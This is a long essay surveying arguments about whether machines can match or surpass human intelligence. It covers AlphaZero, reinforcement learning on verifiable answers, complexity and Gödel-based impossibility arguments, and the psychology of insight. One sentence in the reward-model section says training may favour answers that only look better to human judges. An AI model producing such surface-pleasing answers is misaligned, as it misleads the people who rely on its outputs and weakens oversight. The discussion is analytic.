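In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, tempting Black to push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice leaves White better off because Black's pawn has moved, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

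The study had only four players and about a hundred puzzle attempts, so it can't establish much, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It had no control group of grandmasters who did the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge, although world champions do that anyway. The examples are still hard to reconcile with the idea that AlphaZero is only faster. They also show people learning from a machine in the way Polanyi thought people learn much of their skill from each other, by example and without being told the rule.

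### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

A language model has no opponent to beat, so winning can't show that its essay or proof is good. For some tasks, though, a program can act as a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer without having to find it. The program can compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on test cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names rewards based on such checks as one reason that reinforcement learning became central to the "reasoning" models of 2024 to 2026.

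Training starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less so. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem, so many researchers expected language models to discover new methods, as AlphaGo Zero had.

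Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned this using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Here is an invented case with two problems:

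| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model appears four times as good if it gets one attempt, but it appears to have lost half of what it could do if it gets 256.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this across tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems it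 rarely got right, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did let it solve more problems than before.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* after training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it could then solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible because Yue and colleagues claimed this limit only for the methods they tested, and left open whether more training would overcome it.

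Two papers help to explain the limit. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1 attempt in 100. In 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly succeed, so pass@1024 counts the problem as solvable. But if training uses groups of eight attempts, as Yue and colleagues did in some experiments, 92 per cent of the groups will contain no correct solution to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems like this, which the model tends to stop solving under ordinary training. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems, while training as usual on the rest, preserved the rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can't learn from problems with no correct attempts through ordinary training, and needs some extra structure before rewards can help.

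The dispute has limited bearing on the sceptic's objection, because the limit that Yue and colleagues found is set by the base model. A base model that has learned from millions of people and gets a thousand attempts may well solve problems that no single one of those people could. Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a fifty-step argument without error about once in 200 tries, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will succeed in about 95 per cent of tries. Producing the whole argument given enough attempts doesn't show that the base model already had this ability, since, as Yue and colleagues point out, a program that typed at random could eventually do the same.

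### When there is no signal of success

All of these methods need a signal that tends to favour better answers over worse ones. Pooling relies on agreement, which is a useful signal only where people's errors differ. AlphaGo Zero used the results of its games, and reasoning models use verifiers. The signal also has to vary from one attempt to the next. A beginner who only played world champions would lose every game, so the results wouldn't show which moves were better. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. A fixed set of maths problems is not guaranteed to match the model's ability, which is why problems at the edge of that ability cause so much trouble.

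Many abilities, such as consoling a friend or judging whether a philosophical argument is deep, can't be checked automatically. Developers can instead collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. A system trained to score well on the reward model may still come to write better than the people who judged the answers, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But once its answers differ in ways the judges can't see, their preferences no longer show which is better, and training may favour answers that only look better. So these abilities still have a ceiling, set by what people can recognise, which is usually higher than what they can do.

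That ceiling applies to some common-sense questions more than others. Anyone can find out what a wet teabag does to a letter by leaving one on it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Whether a remark at a funeral was tactful, however, depends largely on how people take it. A system might predict their reactions better than any one of them could, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the system to be right about tact when everyone else was wrong.

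## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be reproduced by machine

Several critics argue that no method could reproduce human intelligence as a whole, however long people tried. Someone could agree with them and still accept that engineers don't need a theory of a capacity to reproduce it, and that a trained system can outdo its teachers. One argument starts from the kind of system a human being is, another from the amount of computation that learning would take, and a much older one from mathematical logic.

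### Complex systems and the limits of models

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of a book they published in 2022 and revised in 2025. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They hold that general human intelligence in a machine is impossible, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
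2. Nobody can construct a mathematical model that captures the whole behaviour of a complex system.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system is one whose parts and interactions keep changing, which takes in energy so that it never settles down, and which behaves differently in different contexts. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, because its parts and the way they interact stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith claim that mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They are materialists, so they don't claim that the brain contains anything beyond physics.

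The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average along one long history equals the average across many separate histories. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it thousands of times will average about 3.5, and so will thousands of people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose every player starts with £100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. After one round half the players have £150 and half have £60, which averages £105, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. In a long game heads and tails come out roughly equal, so a typical player's wealth changes each round by a factor of

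$$\sqrt{1.5\times 0.6}=\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a tiny number with extraordinary luck hold most of the money. Anyone who took the average as a guide to their own future would be badly wrong.

Engineers training a network also rely on an average. They treat the network's average error on a sample of cases as an estimate of its error in use. The estimate is reliable only if later cases come from the same source as the sample, in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so no training data can represent future ones.

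The gamble doesn't establish this, because its rules never change and anyone who knows them can calculate both the average and the typical result. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent learning either. If a mint makes half its coins with two heads and half with two tails, a person who picks one coin and tosses it for ever gets all heads or all tails, while the average across coins is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet someone who has watched a few of these coins can predict every toss of a new one after the first. Learning fails when the future differs from the past in ways that the past gives no clue to, and whether human life is like that is a separate question.

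People live in the same changing world and don't foresee much of it either. A machine with rough models might cope too, if getting by on rough and often mistaken expectations counts as coping. If coping instead requires accurate prediction, people can't cope with a stock-market crash any more than a machine can. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the brain responds adequately to new situations without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But if a brain does this without an accurate model of the world, it's unclear why a machine would need one.

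### Copying one brain and building another mind

Landgrebe and Smith's best evidence bears on whether a machine could copy a particular person's brain closely enough to predict what she will do next, not on whether some other system could be intelligent. They are answering physicists who hold that a universal computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings the brain exchanges energy with. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will upload a person to a computer. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build an intelligent machine, because no two intelligent people have their particles in the same arrangement. Similarly, someone who can't calculate where a particular hurricane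 will come ashore may still be able to write a program that simulates realistic hurricanes.

The premise that computers run only models is similarly ambiguous. Every program is a mathematical object, but it doesn't have to be a model of the thing whose abilities it matches. AlphaZero is not a model of any grandmaster. Saba (2022), reviewing *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, adds that people can build systems they cannot model. For example, a program written in Lisp can change its own behaviour while it runs. No general method can predict what every such program will do, but an ordinary computer can run them.

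Saba thinks the book may be the strongest case yet against human-level AI, and he is convinced that no known mathematics can model the mind. But he doubts that this makes human-level AI impossible, since "never" is a very long time and someone may discover the missing mathematics.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same point in more detail. Rapaport, a computer scientist, distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems (the "Epistemic Cannot") from the claim that there can't be one (the "Logical Cannot"). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They compare their thesis to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break known laws of physics, and they identify no law that an intelligent machine would break.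 They also compare it to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and they rely partly on the opinions of Feynman and the physicist Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Their 2026 paper clarifies that simulating a brain may be possible in principle but that nobody can obtain the model in practice, which is still an Epistemic Cannot.

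Rapaport also questions whether intelligence needs a complete model. The relevant standard for a driverless car is having fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not proof that it will never crash. He thinks a complete model might even be a handicap, because an animal that took in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act.

### What weather forecasting shows about partial models

Weather is a useful test of how much a partial model can do, because Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex and forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened. In 2023, Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a machine-learned forecaster, in *Science*. GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the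 next one, reaching a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. When tested on years after its training data, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one.

GraphCast learned to forecast from reconstructions of past weather. Physicists had used the equations of the atmosphere to make those reconstructions, but nobody programmed the equations into GraphCast. Small errors in its forecasts also grow, so after about two weeks a forecast for a particular day is little better than the average for the season. A model can therefore be far from complete and still be more useful than any unaided person.

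Landgrebe and Smith could point to an experiment reported in 2025, in which Sun and colleagues trained several versions of another weather network, FourCastNet, and removed every strong tropical cyclone from one version's training data. All the versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather overall, but that one could not accurately forecast the most violent cyclones. Landgrebe and Smith warn of this kind of failure, where good average accuracy hides poor performance on events unlike those in the data. However, versions missing the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin still showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from such storms elsewhere. Whether a situation counts as new therefore depends on whether the network can apply what it learned from other situations.

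Conversation may be harder for a machine than weather because people, unlike the atmosphere, react to the machine's output, and their reactions change what it has to deal with next. Saba makes this point about driverless cars, whose collective behaviour could change the rules of the road that they had learned. According to Rapaport, the book went further and claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation taken as a whole. ChatGPT appeared the same year. Language models don't always respond appropriately, but they now sustain long conversations on almost any subject, so the claim about data looks much too strong.

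In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accept that flaws in AI benchmarks don't prove their thesis. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed data will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text missing from their training material. As a general claim, this is already false in small cases, since the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock answered thousands of sums it had never seen. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably reply that addition, unlike life, has fixed rules.

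If their argument succeeded, it would show that machines cannot match people, and therefore cannot surpass them, at anything that requires open-ended adaptation. It wouldn't apply to games or other tasks with fixed rules. After the replies, the argument supports only the weaker claims that nobody is likely to make an exact copy of a working brain and that success on past data doesn't guarantee success in new conditions. A machine could still get better results than people, who also do badly in conditions unlike any they have met.

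### The Ingenia theorem

Human thinking may well be a form of computation, according to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that people still couldn't produce it by machine learning, because the learning would take far too long:

1. To train a machine to behave as people do, an engineer has to solve a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning.
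2. No method can solve AI-by-Learning in a realistic amount of time.
3. So nobody can train a machine to behave as people do.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She sees examples of situations together with what people did in them. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so a larger *n* allows more complex situations. For a situation *s*, people might show any behaviour in a set $B_s$, out of all the possible behaviours *B*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

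$$p_A\ge c+\epsilon(n)$$

$p_A$ is the probability that the program does something human-like in a new situation drawn at random from the same distribution as Ingenia's examples. The chance level *c* is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If there are ten possible behaviours and people would show two of them, *c* is 20 per cent. The last term is a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than some fixed power such as 1/*n*². In the example above, a program that was human-like 21 per cent of the time might therefore be good enough. Ingenia can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

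A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a tractable method for it would yield tractable methods for many famous hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

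The proof shows by reduction that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of *n* zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program up to a certain length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.

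Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were human behaviour, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, her method has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats chance, so she would repeat the process and keep the best result. If none exists, nothing her method produces can do noticeably better than chance. She could conclude from a best score of 60 per cent on plenty of fresh examples that a perfect program exists, and from a score very close to 50 per cent that it doesn't. She would have solved an intractable problem in a realistic time, so her fast method can't exist.

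Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it carefully. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make the pieces and put them together would be a tractable way to make the whole.

### The distribution in the proof

The proof's weak point is its reduction. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia's method has to work on whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even if that source has nothing to do with people. The informal account describes a method for learning human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Computer scientists have long known that no fast method can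 learn all such sources, but this doesn't prove that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows that if the proof did apply to particular tasks, it would rule out tasks that networks can already do. The proof does not depend on the data being human behaviour, so one could replace human-like intelligence with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then show that no network could learn to label these pictures, which networks have done since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

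Human behaviour has much structure that the proof leaves out. People playing chess, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A learning method can suit one kind of structure and fail on others. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs partly because their design fits the structure of images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is intractable to learn.

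One possible repair is to note that people can carry out algorithms, such as encrypting messages by hand, whose outputs are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that the task might be much easier for a learner that also saw the intermediate steps. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour cannot be learned. His objection seems to defeat the theorem as a proof about human intelligence, but the theorem remains a sound result about learning from arbitrary sources.

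Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, writing that the sun would die out before machine learning produced human-level AI. They cite the theorem as proof that this learning is intractable, so Guerzhoy's objection applies here too. They add that existing computational models of human capacities are either tractable but narrow, or general but intractable. This is evidence about the theories that cognitive scientists have so far, and engineers have often managed without such theories. Radboud University's report on the article relays a comparison between AI models and tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison is a good warning against treating a successful model as an explanation of the mind. But tide tables also gave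 sailors better results than their own judgement, without any understanding of the moon's pull.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would limit how well machines can imitate people more than what machines can achieve. Under AI-by-Learning, a program succeeds when it does what people would do, so a winning chess move that no person would play would count as an error. By that standard, the network that Silver and colleagues trained to predict experts' Go moves was more successful than AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaGo Zero was the better player.

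### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer can apply such rules, and a program that prints mathematical statements is in effect a formal system. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

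For any formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about whole numbers that is true exactly when *F* doesn't prove it. If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that *F* can represent in arithmetic. But that would amount to proving that *G* is false, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is true.

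Lucas and Penrose apply this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that some formal system *F* captures everything a mathematician could ever come to see is true in arithmetic.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is sound, so *F* is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* can't prove its own statement *G*.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. So the mathematician can see something that *F* can't prove, and *F* didn't capture everything after all.

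Since this works for any *F*, Penrose concludes that mathematical insight is not computation. He suggests that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, is that step 4 claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician also has to know that *F* is consistent, which a consistent *F* can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But an *F* that captured a mathematician's whole reasoning would be so complicated that nobody could tell by inspecting it that it was free of contradictions. The mathematician might not even recognise it as a description of her own mind.

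Experience gives little reason for confidence that mathematicians' reasoning is free of contradiction. Gottlob Frege built a logical foundation for arithmetic from axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. But a machine can also correct mistakes. Turing had already said in 1947 that results like Gödel's apply only to machines that never err, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

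In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty with a new version, in which a mathematician who knows that her reasoning is sound supposes that she is *F* and derives a contradiction. Penrose concludes that she cannot be *F*. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the contradiction comes instead from the assumption that she knows her own reasoning to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer, so we cannot conclude from it that she is not one. Most logicians and philosophers who have written on the argument reject it.

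If Penrose were right, a computer could not copy the process behind mathematical insight, although he allows that another kind of device might do so by using the same physics as the brain. Computers could still surpass people at most of what mathematicians do. Every theorem that follows from an accepted set of axioms has a finite proof, and a program that checked all possible proofs in order would eventually find it. This search would be hopelessly slow, but Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how much a better program could speed it up. People would keep an advantage only in finding new axioms and in recognising that the existing ones are consistent.

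## What psychology knows about insight

Penrose used "insight" to mean a mathematician's ability to see that a statement is true. Psychologists usually mean something narrower. They can often produce it in a laboratory within minutes by giving someone a small puzzle and waiting for them to get stuck. They can't fully explain what happens next, but they know more about it than the argument from ignorance suggests.

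Here is one such puzzle. Matchsticks spell out a false equation in Roman numerals:

$$\text{III}=\text{III}+\text{III}$$

The task is to make the equation true by moving one stick without removing it from the equation. Many people start by moving sticks from one numeral to another, which can't work here. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign and gives III = III = III.

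The puzzle tends to produce the usual markers of insight. The solver reaches an impasse, then restructures the problem by seeing the plus sign as two loose sticks. The answer seems to arrive suddenly, and the solver feels confident of it without checking. These markers don't always occur together, and experiments differ in which ones they require.

### Why people get stuck and how they get free

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson tried to explain why people reach an impasse on puzzles that they eventually solve, even though they must have been able to solve them all along. He proposed that past experience shapes how people first represent a problem, which limits the solutions they consider. If none of those solutions works, they stay stuck until the representation changes.

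Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, tested two ways that insight might happen. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption, such as that the plus sign has to stay. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar pattern into parts, such as seeing an X as two slanted sticks. They predicted that assumptions about a whole equation would be harder to drop than assumptions about one number. They also predicted that a pattern would be harder to break up if its parts mean nothing by themselves, so an X, whose sticks aren't numerals, would be harder to split than VII, which is made of V, I and I.

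Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each puzzle. They later solved a second set with different numbers but the same kinds of solution.

| Example from the first set | Solution | What the solver has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and the plus sign | 155 s | 38 s |
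| III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign and the form of the equation | 300 s | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The X, by splitting it | 140 s | 42 s |

A median of 300 seconds means that at least half the students ran out of time. The order of difficulty matched the predictions, and Knoblich and colleagues found the same order of median times in 38 other people who solved different equations. They expected the differences to disappear in the second set, because an assumption that someone has dropped should stay dropped. But the experimenter told students the solution whenever they ran out of time, so some may just have remembered the trick, which makes the first set better evidence. *Resolving Impasses in Problem Solving* reports that people's eye movements during matchstick puzzles also fit the theory.

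MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2001) proposed a different explanation, called progress monitoring. They thought that people pick moves that seem to bring them closer to the goal, and look for a new approach only when no available move makes enough progress. Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to join three rows of three dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen.

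Covering nine dots with four lines requires an average of 2.25 dots per line. A line along the top covers three, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two per line. A line down the right side and another along the bottom each cover two more, so the solver is still on track. The plan fails only at the fourth line, because two dots remain and no single line from the bottom left corner covers both. A solver who looks only a line or two ahead gets no early warning, and so has little reason to consider extending lines beyond the square, which the solution requires.

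Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich compared the two explanations using matchstick puzzles that take two moves. The number of people who solved a puzzle depended strongly on how much they had to change their representation of it, and little on how well rules of thumb for choosing moves worked. This favours representational change, at least for matchstick puzzles. But the two theories are compatible, since one describes what has to change and the other describes when a person starts looking for a change.

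Robert Weisberg argued that insight is ordinary problem solving, which uses memory, trial and error, and learning from failure. In 1981 he and Joseph Alba reported that giving people the supposed key idea of an insight problem often didn't lead them to the solution. If people needed only one sudden change in how they saw the problem, the hint should have been enough. Other psychologists replied that these problems take further work after the insight, as Metcalfe and Wiebe recount in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (1987). If Weisberg is right, engineers have less to explain, because computers already search, remember and learn from failure in some form.

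### Whether solutions arrive suddenly

Weisberg and Alba also said that there was no evidence for a special process of insight, and Metcalfe and Wiebe agreed that this had been true at the time. To look for evidence, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked students to mark on a line, every 15 seconds, how close they felt to a solution. In one of the insight problems, water lilies double in area every day and take 60 days to cover a lake, and the students had to work out when the lilies cover half of it. The answer is day 59, because one more doubling covers the rest. For comparison, the students also solved algebra problems from a school textbook.

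Students' feelings of warmth rose gradually over the last minute before a correct answer on the algebra problems, but rose little on the insight problems until the answer came. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured this difference using a correlation called gamma, which would be 1 if warmth always rose more gradually on algebra problems and 0 if there were no tendency either way. The average was 0.35, which means that, ignoring ties, warmth rose more gradually on the algebra problem in roughly two out of three comparisons. The students could also predict to some extent which algebra problems they would solve (a correlation of 0.40), but their predictions for insight problems were not reliably better than chance (0.08).

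Only 39 of the 73 students gave usable warmth ratings, and gradual and sudden solutions overlapped a lot. The ratings show that people often can't feel a solution coming, but the brain could still have been making steady progress that they couldn't sense. Metcalfe and Wiebe also admitted that they had no clear criterion for an insight problem, and suggested defining one by its pattern of warmth ratings, which would make insight sudden by definition.

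The type of problem is a poor guide to whether people solve it with insight, since they may work out the same magic trick with or without a feeling of insight. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* reports that people explained tricks with insight in 29 per cent of 971 trials, and that warmth ratings didn't differ between the two kinds of solution. The suddenness people remember may therefore differ from the suddenness in the ratings they give as they work.

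In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004) avoided the problem of classifying puzzles by using only one kind and asking people after each solution whether it had come with an "Aha!" In a typical puzzle, people had to find one word that goes with each of *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*. The answer is *apple*. The thirteen people with usable brain scans solved 59 per cent of the puzzles and reported insight for 56 per cent of their solutions. A region towards the front of the right temporal lobe, which is near the ear, was more active when they solved a puzzle with insight than when they solved one without it.

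Brain scans are too slow to time a flash of insight, so the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 other people. When someone solved a puzzle with insight, a burst of fast activity began over roughly the same region about 0.3 seconds before they pressed a button to report the solution. A burst of slower activity towards the back of the head came about a second before the fast one. Jung-Beeman and colleagues interpret the slower burst as the brain briefly reducing visual input, which might make a faint association easier to notice.

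This is evidence against the view that insight differs from other solutions only in how people feel about it afterwards. It also limits when the answer becomes conscious, because pressing a button takes about that long. But it doesn't explain how the brain found *apple*. The location is also uncertain. *Deconstructing Insight* reports a similar fast burst further back in the brain and no sign of the slower one, although its participants rated suddenness instead of reporting an "Aha!" Experiments that stimulate the region electrically disagree too. *Illumination Onset* cites some in which people then solved more puzzles with insight, while *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports no significant effect.

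### What changes in the brain

A new representation should appear as a change in brain activity. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) looked for this change in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*. They scanned 31 people who were trying to recognise objects in high-contrast black-and-white pictures. Such a picture looks like meaningless blotches at first, but the viewer may suddenly see a spider in it. After each picture, people rated how sudden, pleasant and certain their answer had felt, and the researchers added the ratings to measure insight.

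Becker and colleagues compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after a picture appeared with the pattern when the person reported an answer. In two areas of visual cortex, the pattern changed more when the person reported a stronger insight. To test whether the new pattern was related to the object, they measured how similar the objects were using two artificial neural networks, one trained on photographs and one on text. A spider, for example, might score as more similar to a snail than to a doorknob. After a strong insight, the similarities between the brain's responses to different pictures matched the networks' similarities more closely.

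Five days later, people's odds of naming an object were about twice as high if they had recognised it with strong rather than weak insight. This memory advantage was associated with more change in visual cortex and more activity in the front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

These results support Ohlsson's claim that the representation changes and locate part of that change. But the effects on brain activity were small, and the experiment can't establish that they caused the better memory. People also took a median of only 3.5 seconds to recognise an object correctly, so they could hardly have reached an impasse like the one in the matchstick puzzle. Becker and colleagues found, though, that people who felt strong insight with the pictures also tended to feel it when unscrambling words. This links the feelings in the two tasks but doesn't show whether the same process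 produces both.

No experiment has yet shown how the brain finds a better representation among the many it could try. Knoblich and colleagues could predict which matchstick puzzles would be hard because they had worked out the relevant assumptions in advance. Nobody can list the relevant assumptions for a mathematician who has been stuck for weeks. In Marr's terms, psychologists can describe some of what changes and some of the hardware involved, but not the algorithm. In *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, Ormerod and Ross suggest that research has drifted from how people solve misleading problems to how solutions feel.

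### False insights

People tend to trust sudden answers, often with good reason. Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave people word puzzles, anagrams, rebuses (picture puzzles) and fragmented drawings. On all four, answers that came with insight were more likely to be correct than answers worked out step by step. According to the summary in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, they explain that insight produces either a complete answer or none, whereas someone reasoning step by step can run short of time and guess from a partial result.

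The size of the advantage varies. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports on 435 people who attempted puzzles like *pine, crab, sauce*. Of the answers that came with insight, 63 per cent were correct, compared with 38 per cent of other answers. On another word puzzle the figures were 38 and 19 per cent, so most answers that came with insight were wrong.

A feeling of insight can also make a claim seem more true when the person hasn't worked out the claim itself. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people true and false statements, some of which contained a scrambled word. People rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had unscrambled a word in it, even when the statement was false and although solving the word gave them no evidence about the statement. The effect was strongest when the word had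 come to them with an "Aha!"

Grimmer and colleagues (2022) induced false insights. They had people read related words, then gave them anagrams that resembled another related word but spelled something else. People often gave the wrong word and reported an "Aha!", though a weaker one than for correct answers. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people reported strong insight with 40 per cent of their wrong identifications.

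The feeling of certainty is therefore useful but fallible, and it seems to come from a process at least partly separate from the one that finds the answer. This weakens any argument that a machine without the feeling cannot reliably find the truth. People may also exaggerate the importance of insight. *The Aha! Glow* describes studies in which people overestimated its contribution to creative work compared with that of sustained effort.

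### Sudden switches in simple networks

Behaviour can change abruptly without a special mechanism. For example, when a network learned to add on a 113-hour clock, its scores on new sums jumped even though training had changed its parameters gradually. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) directly compared sudden learning in networks and people.

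People and neural networks both had to judge which way a cloud of coloured dots was moving. Partway through, without warning, the colour of the dots began to predict the correct answer. Some people never noticed this, while others noticed, often after a long delay, and then abruptly improved. Some of the networks behaved in much the same way.

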